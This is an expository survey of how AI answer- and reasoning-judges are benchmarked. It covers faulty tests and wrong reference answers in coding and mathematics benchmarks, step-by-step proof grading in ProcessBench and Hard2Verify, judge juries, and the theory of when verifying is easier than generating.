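In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix fails if it uses another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a fix for three bugs and check all three.

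The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set. The true share may be higher, because the audit did not cover 362 of the problems.

Faulty tests affect some models more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it knew of the parameter from the project's release notes. On that task, the label "correct" partly reflects having seen the project during training.

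OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249.

The two reviews differed most over thin tests, which let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered these the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Thin tests are probably easier to overlook than overly strict ones, which draw attention by failing correct programs.

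By the time of the audit, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks account for only 70% of the score, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Perhaps the tests checked too little, or the model guessed or had memorized an unstated detail.

Jiang and colleagues tested judges on programming-contest problems, which avoid some of this trouble because their tests compare outputs and do not depend on the names inside a program. The tests can still cover too few cases to catch a real bug, and a judge that finds the bug is then marked wrong.

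### Wrong reference answers in mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of original, very difficult mathematics problems assembled by the research organisation Epoch AI. By its launch, expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem once, and second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024).

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The collection had grown since 2024, so the early estimate does not cover quite the same problems, but expert review had evidently missed most of the errors.

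Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose after the correction and that the rankings stayed similar. Both results are expected when answers are hard to guess. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, and a model that fails is very unlikely to give the same wrong answer. A model with true accuracy $a$ then scores about $a(1-e)$, where $e$ is the share of wrong references, so the errors lower all scores by the same proportion.

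### What label error does to a judge's score

A judge that answers "correct" or "incorrect" can agree with a wrong label by making a mistake of its own. Let $a$ be the judge's true accuracy and $e$ the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose the two kinds of error are independent. The judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

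With a true accuracy of 95% and 5% label error, this gives 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%. A perfect judge would score 95%. A tester who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation:

$$a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

Independent label errors also slightly narrow the gap between judges' scores. Two judges with true accuracies of 97% and 95% would score 92.3% and 90.5%, so a gap of 2 points becomes 1.8. The better judge still scores higher on average.

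The independence assumption often fails, and then the judges' ranking can change. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Judge A is right on 970 items, and its 30 mistakes all fall on items with correct labels. It agrees with 920 labels and scores 92%. Judge B is right on only 950 items, but 30 of its 50 mistakes match the wrong labels. It agrees with those 30 and with 930 of the 950 correct labels, so it scores 96%, four points higher than Judge A despite being less accurate.

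Shared mistakes of this kind are likely when a language model helped produce the labels, particularly if the judge belongs to the same model family. They can also arise when a wrong reference answer reflects a common misconception.

Each mislabelled item can wrongly credit one judge and wrongly penalise the other, so label error can shift the gap between two judges by up to twice the error rate. If 5% of the labels are wrong, only a lead of more than 10 points guarantees that the leading judge is more accurate on the test items. Real errors will seldom be so lopsided, but leading scores are often much less than 10 points apart. On the VerifyBench of Yan and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b scored 95.85% and Qwen3-32B 95.80%, a difference of one response in 2,000, so a single wrong label could reverse their order.

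The way testers select questions can increase the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions have a wrong reference answer, and the tester keeps only questions that the generator answers inconsistently. If the generator is inconsistent on 20% of the correctly labeled questions and half of the mislabeled ones, the tester keeps 190 correctly labeled questions and 25 mislabeled ones. The mislabeled share rises from 5% to nearly 12%.

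Testers can find many wrong labels with little effort by rechecking items where strong judges disagree with the label, but this misses the wrong labels that those judges agree with. Correcting only the disagreements therefore tends to raise the judges' scores, even if the mistakes they share with the labels remain. Testers can estimate how many of those mistakes are left by also rechecking a random sample of the items where the judges and labels agree.

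## Judging a chain of reasoning step by step

On hard problems, solutions with correct final answers often contain faulty reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to read solutions written by open models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found mistakes in 3.5% of those to GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school problems, and 18.8% of those to MATH. They found mistakes in 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, two sets of olympiad-level problems.

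A judge of reasoning therefore has to examine the steps. In the usual test, the judge sees a problem and a solution split into numbered steps, and must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

### What makes a step wrong

The incorrect Jeff and Brad solution goes wrong at x = 25. The next step multiplies 25 by 4 and gets 100, which is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable whether such later steps are wrong, so they ask only for the first error. *Hard2Verify*, the benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, counts every step that depends on an earlier error as wrong, as competition markers do. Its flawed solutions contain about five wrong steps each on average, so a judge that lists only the first will miss most of them and score lower.

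An early error is easy to overlook because the later steps are consistent with it. In the Jeff and Brad problem, the final answer reveals the mistake, but a proof usually has no final answer to check.

A proof can omit a case even if every line in it is true. Annotators for Hard2Verify mark the last step wrong if the proof as a whole misses a case. If the gap is in the argument for an intermediate result, they mark the step that states that result. Their instructions give the example of a proof about all real numbers that treats positives and negatives separately but checks only the integers among the positives. The example also leaves out zero, apparently by accident.

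A step can also be true but unjustified. Suppose a solution reads "Jeff gets more than Brad, so Jeff gets 80 dollars." Both statements are true, but the second does not follow from the first. That gap is easy to see, but to find one in an olympiad proof, a judge needs some idea of what a complete argument would require. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, acting as judge, accepted the step.

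People also find it hard to judge reasoning step by step. Zheng and colleagues' annotators did not have to solve the problems, but when they were unsure how a correct solution would go, they became hesitant, and their work was slower and worse. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions, which the judges in the test do not get.

### Labels made by people

Much of the work on process reward models began with PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. Annotators marked individual steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems as good, neutral or bad. Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels, counting good and neutral steps as correct.

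Harder problems need more annotators and more time. For ProcessBench, three experts read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions. Even among the Omni-MATH solutions it kept, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed ones, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones. Some of that difference comes from the task itself, because experts who agree that a solution is flawed can still disagree about where the error is.

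Discarding the solutions that experts disagreed on probably makes the test easier. Experts disagreed more over flawed solutions, so discarding them may also make 51.8% an underestimate of how often right answers on Omni-MATH come from flawed reasoning.

Annotators for Hard2Verify had the official solutions and could use software, but still needed an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review one.

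### Labels made by continuing the solution

Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, replaces the annotators with computation. A language model takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it many times, and a checker compares each final answer with the reference answer. The share of continuations that reach the right answer is an estimate of how good the step is. A developer who wants a yes-or-no label can mark the step correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

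The share depends on the step, but also on how well the continuing model can solve the rest of the problem. Here is what happens with eight continuations per step, for some invented success rates:

| Step and continuing model | Success rate of one continuation | Chance that the step gets the label "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step, hard problem, weak model | 5% | 34% |
| Correct step, hard problem, strong model | 50% | 99.6% |
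| Wrong step, easy problem, model sometimes repairs the mistake | 30% | 94% |

The weak model labels a good step "wrong" about two times in three, while the strong model almost always labels it "correct". The wrong step on the easy problem is also usually labeled "correct", because the model repairs the mistake at least once in eight attempts. Scoring each step by the share of attempts that succeed doesn't solve the problem, since the good step would get 0.05 from the weak model and the wrong step 0.30.

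Sampling more continuations reduces the noise but takes more compute. At a success rate of 5%, a developer needs 59 continuations per step for a 95% chance of at least one right answer, which is more than 500 for a nine-step solution. Extra continuations also give the model more chances to repair a wrong step.

Continuation measures both whether a step is true and how useful it is. A true step that leads to a dead end lowers the success rate and gets a poor label. These labels suit a developer who wants to steer a search towards answers, but not one who wants to find errors.

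Zheng and colleagues also object that models often reach right answers through faulty reasoning, so a right answer is weak evidence that the steps were sound. They further expect labels based on one model's solutions to work poorly on steps that other models write.

### ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions: 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 to problems from each of the other three collections. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote them. Because some models write many short paragraphs and others a few long ones, the team had another model divide the solutions into steps of more comparable size. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

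$$F_1 = \frac{2 \, a_{\text{flawed}} \, a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge identifies the exact step that is wrong, and $a_{\text{sound}}$ is the share of sound solutions in which it reports no error. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 19.0% on flawed solutions and 96.3% on sound ones. Its F1 is 2 × 19.0 × 96.3 / (19.0 + 96.3), or 31.7, while the ordinary average is about 58.

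A judge that guesses scores far below 50 on this scale. If it tosses a coin to decide whether a nine-step solution contains an error, and if so picks a step at random, it will be right on 5.6% of flawed solutions and 50% of sound ones, for an F1 of 10.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd reward model, 7 billion parameters | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
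| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Reward model trained on PRM800K, 7 billion parameters | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Every model in the table does worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, but the drop varies a lot. OpenAI's o1-mini loses 11 points, and Skywork-PRM-7B loses 50. The Skywork model's cut-off, which Zheng and colleagues chose on GSM8K, explains little of its drop. When they chose the best cut-off for Omni-MATH instead, its score there rose only from 21.0 to 23.1.

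The reward model trained on human labels beat the Math-Shepherd one by 25 points. The two probably differ in their underlying language models as well as their labels, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares reward models in a more controlled way, by training them in a shared setup. The model trained on pseudo-labels (machine-made substitutes for step annotations) had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The paper's own method scored 9.2% above a reward model trained with step supervision. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale step supervision, had the best overall result.

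Voting also affects the scores in the table. QwQ-32B-Preview's average of 71.5 comes from the majority of eight verdicts per solution, while o1-mini's score comes from one. When QwQ gave a single verdict, always choosing the most probable next token, it averaged 49.1. Generating text that way may work poorly for a reasoning model, so voting may not account for all of the 22-point difference.

### PRMBench and Hard2Verify

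PRMBench, from 2025, has the judge assess every step instead of only finding the first wrong one. A language model created its test cases by inserting errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, and a human check followed. *Hard2Verify* objects that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally, the same objection Frick and colleagues raised to altered responses.

Hard2Verify uses solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained, and annotators marked 42% of the steps wrong. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are correct throughout. About 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, so a judge gains little from remembering a final answer from training.

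Judges do three tasks: mark every step, name the first wrong step, and accept or reject the whole solution. The scores below are harmonic means, as in ProcessBench.

| Model | Every step | First wrong step | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 | 85.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 60.6 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 | 33.6 |
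| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (reward model) | 35.5 | 37.3 | 64.9 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify, where it reported no error in nearly all the sound solutions but found the first error in only two of the 158 flawed ones (1.3%).

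Several things changed between the benchmarks, and the scores don't isolate the effect of each. The problems are harder, and the generators are stronger and make subtler mistakes. The marking is also stricter about justification. For example, if a proof dismisses a case as "similar" to an earlier one, annotators must check that the earlier argument applies there too.

The reward models' scores are also uncertain, because the team used 100 of the 200 solutions to choose the models' cut-offs. The published rates for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B imply that its test included only 18 fully correct solutions, so misjudging one of them would lower its accuracy on correct solutions by more than five percentage points.

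Hard2Verify describes the reward model's score of 37.3 as well below random guessing, which it puts at 50. That baseline is right for accepting or rejecting a solution, but not for identifying a step. The solutions average 9.3 steps, so the coin-tossing judge from the ProcessBench example would again score about 10, and the reward model's score, though poor, is far better than chance.

Weak judges mostly fail by accepting nearly everything. GPT-4.1 accepted 98.2% of the correct steps but rejected only 14.1% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of the correct steps and rejected 78.7% of the wrong ones.

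Asking a judge for a verdict on every step, then taking the first step marked wrong, often works better than asking directly for the first error. This raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6, so a tester has to try both prompts.

Longer reasoning helped more consistently. When reasoning effort went from low to high, gpt-oss-120b's score for marking every step rose from 61.5 to 74.6. The same change raised the smaller gpt-oss-20b's score from 59.7 to 70.9, while taking the majority of up to 16 low-effort verdicts barely improved it. The team suggests that one careful reading works better than several rushed ones because checking a proof is sequential.

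The team also had the three generators check their own solutions. For each solution, it compared the share of steps the model got right with the share it judged correctly. The second share was usually higher, which the team takes as a sign that checking tends to be easier than solving. But if six of ten steps are correct, a judge that accepts every step also judges six of ten correctly, without any skill. If it rejected just one wrong step and still accepted all the correct ones, checking would look easier than solving.

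### Several judges on one solution

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested newer models on Hard2Verify, alone and in groups. Each juror separately lists the defects it finds, giving the step, an explanation, a severity and supporting evidence for each. Then either one model rereads the solution and merges the lists, or a moderator runs a debate among the jurors. The moderator sees the discussion but not the problem or the solution, so that it does not act as an extra juror.

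GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on its own at marking every step, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. With the simpler prompt from the original benchmark, GPT-5.4 reached 85.3, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8. The lack of improvement between the two GPT models could mean that some of the remaining disagreements come from mistakes in the labels, but with 200 solutions, a difference of two or three points is within sampling error.

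Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after a debate, 13 points above the best copy alone. That copy scored 69.3 with the jury's prompt, which tells jurors to leave out vague criticism, but the same model scored 74.6 in the original Hard2Verify test, which would make the gain about 8 points. The jury still beat Claude Opus 4.6, and it cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions compared with $79.13 for Opus.

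Most of the gain came from pooling the jurors' lists. Counting every step that any juror flagged did better than debate for two of the six juries and worse for four. Majority voting was 9 to 26 points worse than debate because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same steps. Only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps remained after the vote. This may also partly explain why voting helped gpt-oss-20b so little.

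On DeltaBench, a collection of long reasoning traces that includes code and science, the gpt-oss jury scored only 61.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4.

Wang and colleagues also tested another jury, made up of four open models, on 1,920 solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a maths competition. The jury flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers and 505 of the 1,536 with right answers. Some of those 505 probably contain faulty reasoning, as some solutions with right answers in ProcessBench do, but nobody labelled their steps, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

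The generator then retried every flagged problem. It succeeded 71.2% of the time when it was given only the locations of the steps the jury had flagged, and 76.2% when it was also given the explanations and severities. The explanations evidently contained some useful information, though the benchmark scores don't account for them.

### Grading a whole proof

Accepting or rejecting a whole proof is easier to get right than marking each step, because a judge can correctly reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. When GPT-5 marked every step in Hard2Verify, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the published rates imply that the first step it flagged was the true first error in only 107.

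GPT-5 also accepted 36 of the 42 sound solutions, and 78% of the solutions it accepted were sound. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 41 of the 42, but it also accepted 65 flawed ones, so 39% of the solutions it accepted were sound.

Another approach is to use a separate judge for each kind of mistake. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) turns proofs of inequalities into questions with checkable answers, such as finding the largest constant for which an inequality holds. In its benchmark, IneqMath, one judge compares the final answer with the reference answer, and four others look for particular faults in the reasoning. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five.

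The researchers first tried a single judge that assessed the answer and all four kinds of fault together. It agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. The specialised judges did much better on the same set:

| Judge | Fault it looks for | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toy case | Drawing a general conclusion from a few example values | 91% |
| Logical gap | Skipping or failing to justify an important step | 96% |
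| Numerical approximation | Calculating with rounded values where exact ones are needed | 96% |
| Numerical computation | Making an arithmetic mistake | 71% |

Dividing the task seems to help, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The team tried up to eight models in each role and chose among them using the same labelled solutions, which makes the reported accuracies somewhat optimistic. The choice of model made a large difference. For logical gaps, o4-mini agreed with the human labels on 96% of solutions, and GPT-4o mini on 65%.

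The computation judge copies numerical expressions from the solution and writes code to check them. Its published rates imply it passed 22 of the 32 solutions that contained an arithmetic mistake. It skips algebra and approximate equations, and it can copy an expression incorrectly. In the paper's example, a solution includes the false equation 3 + 27/27 + 2/3 = 4, but the judge's code leaves out the 2/3 and so finds no error.

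On the benchmark's 200 test problems, most solutions with right answers were rejected by at least one of the five judges. Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of the problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five judges. For o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%. Judges wrongly rejecting sound solutions probably explains little of the gap. Each reasoning judge accepted 97% or 98% of the sound solutions in the labelled set, so if their mistakes are independent, about 91% of sound solutions would pass all four reasoning judges.

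## When checking is easier than solving, in theory

Unlike the generator, a judge starts with a finished response. How much this helps depends on the problem. A judge can easily check some answers it could never have found, but can check others only by solving the problem again.

### Answers that carry their own evidence

Suppose a problem asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. Dividing by each prime in turn finds 89 on the 24th try, but confirming the answer 89 × 97 takes only one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, a computer can still do the multiplication almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the factors in every case.

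Finding a Hamiltonian cycle is another example. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Twenty points allow about 60 million billion possible routes. To check a proposed route, a reader only has to confirm that it includes every point once and that its 20 steps all follow existing lines.

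Computer scientists describe this difference using two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every question in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe NP also contains questions outside P, but nobody has proved it.

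Deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle is one of the hardest problems in NP, because a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no such algorithm exists. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls generating a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems, but the proof assumes that P and NP differ, which is unproven. It is even less certain that factoring is hard, since it could have a fast algorithm even if P and NP differ.

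The theory is also of limited use to a judge. It describes how hard the worst cases become as problems grow, but many individual cases are easy. And it guarantees quickly checkable evidence only for "yes" answers. For the claim that a graph has no Hamiltonian cycle, nobody knows of a kind of evidence that is always quick to check.

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) applies the idea to AI more loosely. Sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a test of web research, can mean visiting hundreds of websites, but a reader can check a proposed answer with a direct search. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

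Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for code. He proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. But a reference-free judge has to mark the competition problem without the answer key, so it doesn't get this benefit.

### A bare final answer

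A chessboard has 204 squares if you include every size, but nothing about the number 204 helps a reader check it. A judge could quickly reject 64, which leaves out the larger squares, but it would have to count the squares to tell whether 204 or 196 is correct.

Some final answers are easier to check than others. If Jeff and Brad split 100 dollars so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, a reader can check the answer of 80 dollars for Jeff, because Brad then gets 20 and 80 is four times 20. A reader can likewise put a proposed solution back into an equation. But many competition problems ask for a count, a sum or a largest possible value, and the answer is a number such as 204, which usually gives the reader no easy way to check it without the working.

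Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much an answer key helps a judge. Models judged responses to the hardest problems in MATH, and their agreement with the correct labels was scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them. A version of Qwen3 about 400 times smaller scored 0.97 with the reference answers, well above DeepSeek-V3 without them.

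Written steps can also help a judge. Suppose the chessboard solution states that a square with sides of length $n$ can start in $9-n$ columns and $9-n$ rows, which gives $(9-n)^2$ positions, and then adds 64 + 49 + 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1. A judge can check the formula and the addition without having thought of either. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that a generator has to discover a chain of deductions to the conclusion, while a checker only has to confirm that each step in a given chain is valid.

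That argument works best when the steps in a proof are small. If a proof skips a hard step, a judge may have to work it out itself.

### Choosing, judging and producing

Chandak and colleagues compare three tasks by imagining a model that does each one perfectly. Discrimination means picking the right answer from a list that contains one. Verification means deciding whether a single answer is right. Generation means producing a right answer from the question alone.

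A perfect verifier can also discriminate, by checking each answer in the list and picking the one it accepts. But a perfect discriminator cannot necessarily verify, because it relies on the guarantee that one answer is right. Given 64 and 204 for the chessboard problem, it can choose 204 just by ruling out 64. It can't use elimination when 204 is the only answer given, and it will still pick an answer when both are wrong.

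A model can also sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer MMLU-Pro questions from the options alone. It was right 41% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. High pairwise accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a judge can correctly accept or reject a single response.

If a question has only one right answer, generation is at least as hard as verification, because a perfect generator can produce the answer and compare it with the response. A perfect verifier can also generate, by trying possible answers until it accepts one. This takes at most four tries on a four-option question and at most 1,000 on an AIME problem, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If the answer could be any string of text, there are too many possibilities to try.

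A perfect judge of multiple-choice questions could also solve them by checking every option, but an imperfect judge may be far better at judging than at solving. A judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers would accept about 50 of the 999 wrong answers to an AIME problem, so trying every number would not reveal the right one. It could still be very useful for checking one response at a time.

Generation becomes easier when a question has many right answers. If one in 50 possible responses is right, a generator that picks at random needs 50 tries on average. Chandak and colleagues compare this to a dartboard, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can still be hard to find. For example, it is easy to produce two graphs with different structures by giving one more lines than the other. Deciding whether two given graphs with the same number of lines have the same structure can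 be much harder, and no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every pair.

A problem can have many right answers and still be easy to judge, if right answers are easy to tell from wrong ones. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but anyone can recognise one from its last digit.

The generator also has more freedom than the judge. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) describes this for formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building sentences. A program can easily produce some grammatical sentence by applying the rules at random, while a program that analyses sentences must handle any sentence it is given. But producing a sentence with a particular meaning can be as hard as analysing one, or harder. Similarly, a model writing code can choose an approach it knows well, while a judge has to follow the approach someone else chose. This may be one reason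 GPT-4o did worse at judging JudgeBench's coding pairs than at solving the problems, although the strict scoring rule also lowered its judging score.

Chandak and colleagues measured discrimination, verification and generation in Qwen models on MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems. Discrimination scores were much higher than the other two. Verification and generation scores were close, and smaller models were worse at verification. The researchers conclude that accurate verification can be almost as hard as generation.

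The scoring rule makes verifying a single answer look harder than it is. The model saw each option separately and got credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. With ten options, a model that judges each option correctly 95% of the time would earn credit on only about 60% of the questions, if its errors are independent. The ordering therefore holds for judging every option correctly, but a judge could be much better at judging one response than at solving the problem.

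### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Many people who can't name the capital of Australia would recognise "Canberra" as right. Neither task needs much calculation, so the difference between them has nothing to do with P and NP. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish a factual generation-verification gap, between recalling and recognising an answer, from the computational gap between finding a solution and checking it. They also describe an aesthetic gap, as when someone can recognise great writing but not produce it. Problems with checkable answers can't measure this aesthetic gap.

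Researchers studied the gap between verifying and generating facts by teaching eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a medicine that cures a made-up disease. The training text only stated the facts, in several wordings. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to generate the old facts declined faster than their ability to verify them.

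Recognition of this kind is a weak check. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version and continued training, the models gave the new answer when asked directly, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. The models seem to have judged answers partly by familiarity.

GPT-5.4, a commercial model, shows a similar gap. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Guessing accounts for part of this 34-point difference. A model that recognised only the scores it could recall, and guessed at random on the rest, would have a balanced accuracy of 75%, so recognition seems to have added about nine points.

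More reasoning barely improved either ability, probably because a model cannot work out a basketball score it does not remember. On a mathematics problem, longer reasoning can help a judge find the answer or spot a mistake. Exam questions often need both knowledge and calculation, so a gap measured on them could come from either.

### Learning to verify without learning to generate

Could a model learn to verify answers that it still can't produce? Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied a case where this seems especially unlikely. An implicit reward model has no separate layer for scoring. Its score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ comes from the probability that the language model would write that response:

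$$s(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability after training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The score rises only if the model becomes more likely to write the response. This seems to imply that the model must learn to write correct responses to score them highly.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to judge responses without learning to write correct ones reliably. They take the original model and multiply the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\delta$ is the desired gap between the scores of correct and incorrect responses. They then divide all the probabilities by the same number so they add up to 1 again. That division lowers every score for the prompt equally, so every correct response still scores exactly $\delta$ higher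 than every incorrect one. The model now ranks correct responses above incorrect ones perfectly, but its chance of writing a correct one has grown by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

Suppose the original model writes a correct response once in a billion tries, and the factor is 100. The new model ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, but writes a correct response only about once in ten million tries.

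The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that training will find it. It also takes the division of responses into correct and incorrect as given, whereas a reward model has to learn that division. The limit on generation becomes loose when the gap between scores, $\delta$, is large compared with $\beta$. If $\delta$ is ten times $\beta$, the factor is about 22,000.

Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles to test what training does in practice. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on 1,000 graphs with ten points each. Each graph came with one ordering of the points that formed a Hamiltonian cycle and one that did not. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward model scored the correct ordering higher 99.3% of the time. An ordinary reward model, with a separate scoring layer, did so 98.0% of the time. The researchers then had the implicit reward model write one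 cycle for each training and test graph, and none was correct.

The models clearly learned to verify solutions without becoming comparably good at generating them, though the verification may have been easier than it sounds. The graphs averaged about 17 of the 45 possible lines. If the incorrect orderings were random, about six of the ten steps in each would have followed missing lines. A model could then rank most pairs correctly by noticing that one ordering had many missing lines, even if it could not catch a route with a single bad step.

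The failure to generate a route is also due more to the model's limits than to the problem's difficulty. Ten points allow only 181,440 routes, which an ordinary program could try almost instantly. A Hamiltonian cycle contains the evidence needed to check it, so we can infer little from success here about how well a model judges a bare answer like 204.

### A judge that re-solves the problem

If the answer carries no evidence, a judge may have to solve the problem itself and see whether its answer matches. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, a different group from the one that built xVerify, turn this idea into a formula. Their model makes three assumptions:

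- The judge works out its own answer without being influenced by the response, and is right with probability $c$, its solving accuracy.
- If the question has $k$ possible answers and the judge's own answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the $k-1$ wrong answers.
- The judge accepts the response if the two answers match, and rejects it otherwise.

The judge accepts a correct response whenever its own answer is right, so its true positive rate is $c$. It accepts a wrong response only if it makes the same mistake. It is wrong with probability $1-c$, and its mistake matches the response one time in $k-1$, so it accepts a share $(1-c)/(k-1)$ of wrong responses. Because the judge gives only two verdicts, its AUC is the same as its balanced accuracy, the average of $c$ and the share of wrong responses that it rejects. This simplifies to

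$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

A judge can grade responses to a four-option question by solving it and accepting only those that match its own answer. If it solves 60% of such questions, it accepts 60% of correct responses and 0.4/3, or 13%, of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.73. If it solves only 25%, the same as guessing, it accepts 25% of both kinds and its AUC is 0.50.

The same solving accuracy is worth more when there are more possible answers, because two wrong answers are less likely to match:

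| Solving accuracy | 4 possible answers | 10 possible answers | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

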